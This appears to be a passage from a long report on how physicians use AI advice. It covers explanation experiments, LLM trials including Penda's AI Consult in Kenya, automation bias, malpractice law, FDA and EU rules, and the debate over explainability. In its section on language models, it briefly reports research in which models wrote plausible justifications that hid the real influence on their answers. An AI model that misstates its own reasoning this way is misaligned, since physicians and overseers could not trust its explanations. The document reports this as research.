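The heatmap recovered about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy lost with the biased models, a difference small enough to be chance. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faulty explanations obvious and expected participants to notice them. Most of the lost accuracy was in specificity, meaning that clinicians accepted diagnoses the patients did not have. On a ward, a mistake like that could lead to antibiotics for someone whose real problem is heart failure.

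The harm from bad advice was about four times the benefit from good advice. On these figures, a model without heatmaps would stop helping overall once it behaved like the biased version in about one case in five (2.9 ÷ 14.2). With heatmaps, the threshold is about one case in three, though both estimates are rough. The clinicians were answering a web survey and could not re-examine a patient or ask a colleague, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

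### Explained and unexplained doses

Nobody knows the right dose of fluid or vasopressor in septic shock, so researchers cannot mark a prescription right or wrong as they can a diagnosis. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) therefore measured how far advice changed doctors' prescriptions. They gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 cases each, the first four for practice, and asked what doses they would give over the next hour.

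For some patients, the doctors saw only the clinical data. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed to similar patients, the dose recommended by the AI Clinician, or that dose with an explanation. Every doctor worked under all four conditions, and the condition for a given patient varied between doctors. The table shows the average size of the change in dose, up or down, from what doctors chose with clinical data alone.

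| Extra information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes were statistically significant for the AI's advice, with or without an explanation, but not for other doctors' doses. Explaining the advice made no measurable difference. The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5 on average. Those who gave higher ratings were no more likely to follow the explanations, so a hospital can't judge an explanation by asking physicians whether they like it.

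Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have had so little effect because the dose alone had already persuaded everyone who could be persuaded, or because the explanation was too basic. Some doctors commented that the measurements it listed made no physiological sense. The experiment also can't show whether the changed doses were better or worse for the patients.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a later study, tested the same kind of decision in a physical simulation of an intensive care unit. Physicians wrote a prescription and then saw the AI's dose, which was sometimes deliberately unsafe. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials. Physicians whose first prescriptions were furthest from the average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice, so a hospital could not use unusual prescribing to predict who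 would miss an error.

Nagendran and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar results. In a study of 50 general practitioners, only 10% disagreed with an AI's wrong advice about a skin problem. In another, on choosing antidepressants, explanations did not keep clinicians from being misled by deliberately bad recommendations.

### How researchers explain a black box afterwards

The explanation in the sepsis experiment had little to do with why the AI Clinician chose a dose. The system assigns each patient to a state, a group of similar patients, which determines the recommended doses. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for that state. These help show why the patient belongs in the group, but the dose comes from a separate calculation about what happened to past patients. Two patients in the same group could receive identical doses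 with different lists of reasons.

To explain an image model's output, researchers commonly calculate how much it would change if each part of the image changed slightly, then colour the most influential parts. For a model that uses patient records, they can make many altered copies of a record, run the model on each and fit a simple formula to the results. The weights in the formula are then presented as the reasons for the model's output.

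Such methods can mislead even when they are programmed correctly. A model might add 10 percentage points to a patient's risk if she has kidney disease, anaemia or both. If she has both, removing either one from her record leaves her score unchanged, so a method that tests one factor at a time will assign no importance to either. Shapley values, another popular method, split the 10 points equally between the two conditions. But if her physician cured only the anaemia, her score would not change.

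Babic, Gerke and colleagues raised a general objection to explanations of black-box predictions in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). They argued that a second, simpler procedure supplies the rationale after the black box has made its prediction, so physicians feel they understand the prediction without knowing the reasons that produced it. They thought regulators should pay more attention to whether a model is safe and effective in well-designed trials.

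Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). A heatmap can show which part of a lung influenced the output, but not whether the model responded to a patch of infection there or a quirk of the image. A physician who sees colour over a diseased area will tend to assume that the model responded to the disease. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers find faults across many cases, but doubt that explanations can justify trusting a prediction for one patient. They recommend testing the model thoroughly instead.

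Other studies found that explanations improved physicians' average accuracy. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw heatmaps averaged 83.8% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's output. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found a smaller gain among 76 dermatologists, from 79.9% to 82.7%, although 20 of them did worse with the explanations.

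These studies are fairly small, and the wider evidence is mixed. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

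The findings are less contradictory than they look. In Jabbour's experiment too, clinicians gained slightly more from the accurate model when they had heatmaps. An explanation may help a physician make better use of a good model, for instance by pointing to a lesion she can then see for herself. Regulators ask for explanations mainly to protect patients when a model is bad, but nobody has convincingly shown that explanations do this.

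### Readable models as an alternative

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by using readable models instead of black boxes for important decisions. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), she points out that a simple explanation can't match a complex model in every case, because if it did, hospitals could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of patients misdescribes it for the other 10%, and the physician doesn't know which patients those are. A readable model, such as a short points score or the separate curves that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, is its own explanation.

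For ordinary patient records, the evidence mostly favours Rudin over the developers, who usually reply that readable models are less accurate. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for clinical predictions. The two methods had the same AUC on average in the comparisons at low risk of bias, and machine learning looked better mainly in those at high risk.

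An average can hide exceptions, such as the Pittsburgh neural network's clear lead on one pneumonia dataset. Epic's second sepsis model also outperforms its simpler first one, but tuning to each hospital's patients may be a better explanation than the added complexity. Finding out how much accuracy, if any, a readable model loses on a particular decision requires building a good one and comparing it with the black box.

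Readable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own and a formula that lists thousands of them is unreadable. Barnett, Rudin and colleagues (2021) built a network for mammograms that compares parts of a new lesion with stored examples, and in their tests it was about as accurate as an opaque network. A radiologist can inspect those comparisons but still has to work out how the matched parts are alike.

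A readable model does not guarantee better decisions either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked members of the public to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked predicted its output more accurately, but they followed it no more closely when it was right. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Physicians may behave differently with patients. In the pneumonia project, readability helped because researchers had time to check the model before anyone used it.

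### Advice from language models

Language models cannot be replaced with readable models, as Rudin recommends, because nobody has built a readable model that can do the same work. They are now the opaque source of advice that physicians can most easily access, and they will generate an explanation for any suggestion on request. But they produce both the suggestion and the explanation by predicting text, so the explanation may not describe how the suggestion arose.

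Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 could justify an answer without mentioning what had influenced it. They gave the models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models may do this less, but a physician reading a fluent justification still cannot check whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

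Several experiments have measured what physicians do with such advice. Goh and colleagues published one on treatment decisions in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Its preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, describes 92 American physicians who answered open-ended questions about what to do next in five written cases. Half could use only their usual reference sources, and the other half could also use GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

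*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (range 2.7 to 10.2) on a marking scheme that experts had written in advance, and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the physicians who used it. This kind of marking scheme rewards thorough answers, so some of the gain may come from the extra time or from points the model reminded physicians to write down. The result is still fair evidence that a language model can improve a treatment plan on paper.

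An earlier trial by the same group is the closest real case to the physician and model that did worse together. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with a median score of 76% when they could use GPT-4 and 74% when they could not. Physicians gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4, even though it scored 92% alone.

Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test either explanation. The comparison also somewhat favors the model, because the researchers wrote its prompt carefully and gave it a case that was already written up. In a clinic, a physician first has to find out what is wrong with the patient and decide what to write down.

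### AI Consult in Kenya

The largest tests with real patients come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most of the patients there and often can't consult a senior colleague. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's entries in the patient's record to GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in May 2024. The tool then shows a green signal for no problem, yellow for a minor one or red for a critical one, with advice. The officer doesn't have to ask for the advice and can ignore it.

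*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a joint study by Penda and OpenAI, covered about 40,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it, as judged by physicians who reviewed the records. Both reductions are relative, and the study did not show that patients recovered better.

In a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without a nearly identical version of the tool, which used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The officers saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and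 harm such as a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the result probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The tool might lead to anywhere from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

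The trial also shows how often the officers used good advice. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts:

| Experts' rating of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these involved advice that the experts rated as mostly or definitely appropriate, since only 82 alerts in total came with neutral or unsafe advice. Under-reliance was therefore the more common mistake in these clinics, at least after red alerts.

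Some advice did change care. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. The experts also rated the AI group's recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as better. But the tool let officers copy its suggestions into the record, so better notes are weak evidence of better treatment. The groups did not differ significantly in correct use of antibiotics and malaria drugs or in new diagnoses of high blood pressure.

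Agweyu and colleagues mention that Penda already audits its clinicians regularly, which leaves less room for improvement. A clinic with weaker supervision might benefit more, but its staff might be less able to recognize the 4% of red alerts that contain unsafe advice. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in designing or analysing the trial.

### Planted errors and attempts to catch them

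Other researchers have deliberately put errors into a chatbot's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, then about a year old. One group received correct recommendations, while the other received recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases.

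Physicians with the flawed advice scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the scores cover all six cases and the errors affected only the three that contained them, they lowered scores on those three by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult the chatbot, so the training had not made them avoid it. But both groups received advice, so the trial can't show whether physicians with a chatbot that was wrong on half the cases did worse than they would have without one.

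Physicians may be slow to learn from experience that an algorithm's advice is wrong. Digital Health Insights reports on a July 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health* in which an AI classified fictitious patients as either highly or barely responsive to a medicine, although all of them responded equally. Physicians generally kept trusting the classification even as they treated successive patients and saw results that contradicted it. In one of the two experiments, the medicine did not help any patient. Real patients would be harder to learn from, since their results arrive later and vary for many other reasons.

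Making physicians commit to a judgment before they see the advice might keep them from deferring to it too readily. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when its suggestion came first. But physicians who decide first may cling to their first impression and reject good advice, as Goh and colleagues suspected.

A more selective approach is to warn physicians about particular answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint, tested this with 72 physicians who had AI training. They received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half the physicians also learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests and saw a traffic light for each recommendation. The light showed the average accuracy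 rating from three language models of different families.

Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a range of 1.4 to 13.9. The improvement is useful, but the researchers inserted the errors themselves, which probably made them easier for other models to detect than ChatGPT's own mistakes. Language models are trained on much of the same text, so they may make the same mistake about a drug, in which case the physician will see a green light beside the wrong dose.

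## What the law asks of the physician and the developer

A physician who follows a wrong dose recommendation may have to defend that decision in court. To win a malpractice case in the United States, the patient must prove that the physician owed her a duty of care, failed in that duty, and injured her as a result. The duty is to meet the standard of care, which is what a competent physician in the same specialty would do with the resources available. Each side usually calls medical experts to testify about that standard, and the jury decides whom to believe.

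No reported American decision directly settles how a model's advice affects the standard of care. Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care* describes how Michelle Mello and a co-author looked for clues in more than 800 injury cases involving AI or conventional software, many of them outside health care. In September 2026, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues still considered real negligence cases about medical AI too few to show how liability works (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). Most of what follows about malpractice is therefore a prediction based on older law.

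### Oldrug and Newdrug

Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen work through the possibilities with two imaginary drugs for chronic migraine. Oldrug is the standard treatment and has moderate side effects. Newdrug is approved only for a use in cancer patients. Observational studies suggest that it greatly reduces migraines, but its side effects can be severe, so medical opinion is against prescribing it for migraine. A model recommends one of the drugs, and the physician prescribes one. For simplicity, they assume that the right drug heals the patient and the wrong one injures her.

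| Model recommends | Is the model right? | Physician prescribes | Patient | Is the physician liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldrug | Yes | Oldrug | Healed | No |
| Oldrug | Yes | Newdrug | Injured | Probably |
| Oldrug | No | Oldrug | Injured | Probably not |
| Oldrug | No | Newdrug | Healed | No |
| Newdrug | Yes | Newdrug | Healed | No |
| Newdrug | Yes | Oldrug | Injured | Probably not |
| Newdrug | No | Newdrug | Injured | Probably |
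| Newdrug | No | Oldrug | Healed | No |

As the last column shows, the physician is probably liable if she prescribes Newdrug and it injures the patient, and probably not liable otherwise, whatever the model advised.

Suppose the model recommends Newdrug for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. If the physician follows the advice, 80 patients recover and 20 have a good claim against her. If she prescribes Oldrug to everyone, 80 patients are injured and none has a good claim. A physician who cared only about avoiding lawsuits would follow the model only when it confirmed what she already planned to prescribe.

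Fear of lawsuits may also affect when physicians consult an algorithm. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) reports that Tinglong Dai, who studies business analytics, used a theoretical model and found that physicians facing malpractice suits would consult algorithms less when they were unsure of the best treatment, but nobody has shown that real physicians behave this way.

Two rows of the table could change as physicians come to rely on models. If following a good model became part of the standard of care, a physician who rejected correct advice to use Newdrug might be liable, and one who followed incorrect advice to use it might not. Protection for following incorrect advice is likely to come first, because the "respectable minority" doctrine, also called "two schools of thought", protects a physician who follows a practice that a respectable minority of the profession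 accepts. Once enough competent physicians follow a model's advice, the doctrine would cover others who do the same. It would also still protect physicians who keep to the older treatment, as long as a respectable minority shares their view.

### How the law treats each kind of suggestion

Responding to a risk alert rarely requires a physician to depart from the standard of care, because examining a patient who may have sepsis is ordinary practice. The greater legal risk is probably dismissing an alert that turns out to be right, since the hospital's records will show the earlier warning. Psychiatrists interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about cases in which their own assessment of a patient differed from a suicide prediction tool's. A physician who examines the patient and writes down why she disagrees with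 an alert is in a much better legal position than one who never opened it.

Choosing between two standard drugs is usually legally safe too. Drugs A and B are both established treatments for heart failure, so the woman would have little basis for suing a physician who picked the less effective one. Following a dose recommendation is riskier, because the AI Clinician often recommended combinations of fluid and vasopressor that physicians had rarely chosen. A physician who gave an unusual dose would have to justify it, even though fluids and vasopressors are both standard treatments.

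Withholding a usual treatment can also depart from customary care, and the prostate biopsy model mostly changed decisions in favor of withholding it. Medical Economics (2025) reports that courts now weigh evidence-based guidelines as well as custom, and quotes the law professor David Simon, who expects AI to change the standard of care "in certain subspecialties, in fits and starts". If the cancer guidelines recommend acting on a negative result, they give a physician some protection against a claim that she should have prescribed hormones, even if the evidence behind the recommendation later proves weak.

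Off-label suggestions, such as Newdrug, are the most likely to fall outside the standard of care. Competent physicians prescribe off-label every day, so the practice is not a breach in itself. But few would give a gout drug for heart failure based on a model's score. If the drug damaged the woman's liver, she could probably prove a breach. If her heart failure got worse instead, she would also have to prove that the prescription caused the decline, perhaps by replacing a drug that works.

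### What mock jurors thought

Jurors may not reason as legal scholars expect. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this on about 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. The researchers analysed 1,356 responses after excluding about a third of the total, mostly from people who failed comprehension checks.

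Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new American participants, German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on the medical experts they appoint. The table gives the average ratings, and a higher rating means a lower chance of liability.

| Model's advice | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
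|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard, accepted | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard, rejected | Non-standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The German physicians' 6.07 corrects an obvious misprint, 60.07 on a seven-point scale.)

In 2020, the model's support for a dose raised the rating by 1.2 points, whether or not the dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.7 points. Under the traditional doctrine, the model's support should not have affected the rating. In 2023, that support raised the rating by only about 0.4 points among American adults, so its influence may be smaller than the first study suggested. But none of the four groups judged a physician more harshly, to a statistically significant degree, for accepting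 non-standard advice than for rejecting it.

These results suggest that the table of Oldrug and Newdrug is too pessimistic about following a model, but they come from a single story. Participants heard no opposing experts, did not deliberate, and rated reasonableness rather than reaching a verdict. Most real claims settle before they reach a jury, although lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. The story also favoured the physician, because her hospital used the system routinely and, in the 2020 version, the system had every relevant approval. A physician who prescribed the gout drug because of a research tool's score might receive less sympathy.

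### The hospital's share

A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. Many American physicians are independent contractors, but a patient may still be able to sue the hospital if it led her to believe that the physician was an employee.

Hospitals also have their own duty to check that physicians are competent before letting them practise there, and to review them periodically afterwards. A patient could argue that the same duty applies to a model, and that a hospital should find out who validated it, look into its past errors, and keep checking its performance. Courts may find the comparison between software and a physician far-fetched. They are even less likely to require a hospital to supervise each recommendation as the model makes it.

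The closest precedent is *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, in which the New Mexico Court of Appeals refused to hold a hospital strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, for a defective jaw implant that the treating physician had chosen. The court left open whether a hospital must investigate the safety of such products, partly because investigating might be costly and merely repeat the FDA's work.

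That reasoning is weaker for the many models that the FDA never reviews, and the evidence on sepsis alerts also counts against it. Epic's updated model needed very different cut-offs at different hospitals, and only a check on each hospital's own patients could reveal this. A physician cannot run that check at the bedside, so a duty to validate makes more sense for the hospital than for the physician.

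### When software is a medical device

The FDA regulates medical devices, and a program that helps to diagnose or treat disease can be one. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
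2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion rules out the prostate biopsy model because it reads tissue images, and the Taiwanese network because it reads ECGs. The fourth criterion is the hardest for a black-box model to meet.

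To meet it, the FDA recommends telling the professional in plain language what data the software needs, how its developers built and tested it, and whether any of the patient's data are missing. Developers can supply all of this for a neural network. But the agency also wants the professional to understand how the software applied its logic to the individual patient, which is difficult with a black box.

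Two of the FDA's examples show how it decides whether software is a device. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs approved for the patient's cancer. It is exempt because it gives the physician the full reports of the studies behind the ranking and identifies those that best match the patient. Another program ranks authorized treatments for depression in a similar way, but it is a device because it does neither.

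A third program, which learned from 100,000 cases at ten clinical sites, suggests what to do after a mammogram. It fails because its developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the validation data, and does not reveal which variables drove the recommendation. The first two faults come from secrecy and could be fixed by publishing more, but the third may be a true black-box problem.

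A developer might try to solve this problem by adding a list of influential variables. The experiments on explanations give little reason to think this would protect patients, since clinicians who saw obviously faulty heatmaps still followed biased models. A physician could review the list and still be unable to tell whether the recommendation was sound.

The criteria lead to different results for the three suggestions for the woman with heart failure. The FDA lists software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate and blood pressure as a device. Her risk score would probably be a device too, though its developer might be able to argue otherwise if it used only ordinary clinic data. A ranked list of heart failure drugs could be exempt if it followed published guidelines, but a ranking that a model had learned from old hospital records would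 have difficulty meeting the fourth criterion.

The suggestion to use the gout drug fits the exemption least well. The FDA does not expressly exclude off-label advice, but its examples of exempt drug advice mostly involve approved uses or accepted guidelines, and it expects the underlying information to come from well-understood and accepted sources. The developer has no such source to show the physician when the software scores a drug for a use that nobody has tested in patients.

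### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new version with a small correction on January 29. Some stakeholders, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that the 2022 version imposed conditions Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

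The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* explains that the 2022 version treated this software as a device if it could have listed options instead. The FDA still considers a specific output or directive to fail the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules. Because this is enforcement discretion rather than an exemption, a later administration could reverse it without a change in the law.

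One of the FDA's examples is a program that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Physicians often have several reasonable antibiotics to choose from, and the FDA does not explain who decides that only one is appropriate. Both drugs are appropriate for the woman with heart failure, so a program that displayed only drug A would seem to fall outside the new policy. A program that listed drug A above drug B would satisfy the third criterion, even if the same model produced both displays.

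The FDA still holds that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion for avoiding device status, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed its discussion of automation bias and time pressure from the test of whether software merely supports a professional, and concludes that more software can now avoid device status. That discussion was part of the third criterion, and the January 29 correction only deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions there. Both factors remain under the fourth criterion, so the change for urgent decisions is smaller than some summaries suggest.

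The FDA therefore still considers sepsis alarms to be devices. It takes the same view of a program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, although it does not intend to enforce the rules against one that predicts future cardiovascular risk from a few familiar measurements. Advice on vasopressor doses in septic shock would almost certainly also count as urgent. But the guidance is not legally binding, and a developer can argue for a different reading of the statute.

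### Suing the developer

An injured patient could sue a developer for negligence, for example for training a model mostly on white patients and selling it for use on everyone. She could also bring a product liability claim, which generally requires proof of a defect rather than carelessness. The defect might be in the design or a missing warning that the model had not been tested on patients like her.

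American courts have mostly been reluctant to apply product liability to health-care software. They have tended to see it as a service that advises a physician, who makes the decision. That view is harder to defend when the physician cannot check the advice, so courts could treat black-box models differently.

FDA review can block some of these claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the agency's strictest review, shields a manufacturer from many state-law claims that its device was unsafe. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had refused that protection to a device cleared through the quicker 510(k) route, in which the FDA mainly checks whether a product is equivalent to one already on sale. Most AI devices took the quicker route, so their makers can still face these claims. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the intermediate route,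 for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, gives manufacturers the same protection as premarket approval.

Contracts can move the cost of an injury from one party to another. Digital Diagnostics, which sells an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries that the system causes. A hospital might learn how confident the maker of a sepsis or prostate model is in its product by asking the maker to do the same.

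### England and the European Union

English law applies a similar test to the physician. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. *Bolitho* (1997) requires that opinion to have a logical basis, so a court can reject a customary practice that lacks one.

In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) asks when English law would require a doctor to use a diagnostic model that outperforms doctors on average. She argues that accuracy alone cannot create this duty, because the model may not outperform the particular doctor and may do worse for kinds of patients who were rare in its training data. In her view, the duty arises only if regulators have approved the model, a body such as NICE (which issues clinical guidance for the health service) has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information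 about its data and limits. If these conditions were met, a doctor would need a better reason than unease to decline to use the model.

Berz adds the condition that a doctor must be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the model produced a particular result before she is obliged to follow it. If the stakes are high and no reason is apparent, she may have a duty to investigate further before acting. This would give a physician good legal grounds for refusing the gout drug.

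Her proposal depends on tools such as heatmaps and lists of influential variables. She suggests that a doctor who ignores a heatmap that contradicts the model's result could be liable, a standard that most clinicians in Jabbour's experiment might not have met. Confirming the result by ordinary means, such as another scan or a blood test, is a sounder safeguard. Berz accepts that such confirmation can make reliance reasonable even when the model is inscrutable. This works for a diagnosis, but no blood test can confirm that drug A will suit the woman better than drug B.

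Opacity can also weaken a defendant's case in court. In *Keefe v. Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had not taken the noise measurements that the law required, so the court viewed the employee's evidence more favourably. Berz argues that judges could do the same when a hospital has kept no record of a model's output or of how the doctor weighed it.

The EU's AI Act requires some of those records. It classes AI medical devices as high-risk if an outside body must assess them before sale. Developers will have to document how such a system works and how accurate it is, and users such as hospitals will have to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the start of the high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their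 own safety rules, including medical devices.

The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability, but its new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product. The directive covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. Courts will be able to order a developer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the developer refuses. If a model is so complex that a patient would have excessive difficulty proving a defect, she need only show that one is likely. The court will then presume a defect unless the developer rebuts the presumption. Each country's own law still governs claims that a physician was careless.

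## When a suggestion should change what the physician does

Malpractice law mostly protects a physician who keeps to the standard treatment, even when a model's suggestion would have helped her patient more. Clinically, a suggestion should change her decision if following it is likely enough to leave the patient better off. Some writers would also require her to understand the suggestion, which would rule out nearly every black-box model.

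### Does the physician have to understand the advice?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 against requiring clinical algorithms to be explainable. He wrote that people expect experts to explain their advice because they are thinking of fields like structural engineering, where an engineer can use known laws to work out whether a bridge will stand. Physicians know much less about the causes they deal with. They prescribed aspirin and lithium for decades without knowing how the drugs worked, and experienced doctors often can't fully explain their own judgments about patients.

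London also pointed out that good explanations have misled physicians. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the breast and much of the surrounding tissue because they believed that taking more would keep the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in the hope of preventing it, but they got the disease more often than the comparison group. London concluded that careful testing matters more than explanation, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand can harm patients.

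London's examples make a strong case for testing, but the comparison with aspirin is limited. Aspirin is the same substance for everyone, so each patient who takes it adds to what physicians know about how it will affect the next. A model may give every patient a different suggestion, and its developer may change the model next month. London's argument also doesn't help justify an untested suggestion. Even if tests can stand in for an explanation, a suggestion with neither, such as the gout drug for the woman with heart failure, has very little to support it.

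London would also restrict each model to the decisions it has been tested for, much as regulators approve a drug for particular uses. He rejects the usual lesson of the asthma error in the pneumonia project, that models should be readable. This restriction is sensible, but the Pittsburgh researchers learned that their model was unfit for the decision only because they could read one of its rules.

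In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch object on behalf of the patient, who is supposed to make decisions together with her physician. They imagine a patient called Mary and a network that outperforms every human expert. The network puts her risk of developing an aggressive breast cancer at 92%, based on hundreds of factors that no researcher can interpret. When she asks why, her doctor can tell her only that the network is very accurate. In a second version, the network ranks removing both breasts above chemotherapy and hormone treatment. Her doctor can describe the side effects of all three, but can't explain why the treatment she would prefer scored so badly.

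Bjerring and Busch argue that this is different from prescribing aspirin. Even when nobody knows how a drug works, a physician can usually tell a patient what kinds of people took part in the trials and how large the effect was. A network's output, by contrast, might depend on a jumble of education, coffee drinking, hair colour and holidays in Italy.

This reply compares the testing of a drug with the inner workings of a model, but a model can be tested as thoroughly as a drug. A physician can't explain why the prostate biopsy model classed a man as negative, but she can give him figures from a randomized trial for men with the same result, treated with and without hormone therapy. Few patients learn more than that about a drug. When a physician has no such figures, it's usually because nobody has done the study or the company hasn't published it.

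Part of the objection still holds, because if Mary were given a reason, she could check whether it applies to her. Perhaps hormone treatment scored badly because her record wrongly lists a blood clot. She could correct the record if she knew the clot mattered. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, mention simple kinds of explanation, such as highlighting the important text. That could be enough for Mary to find the error, even if nobody could explain why the network weighs clots as it does.

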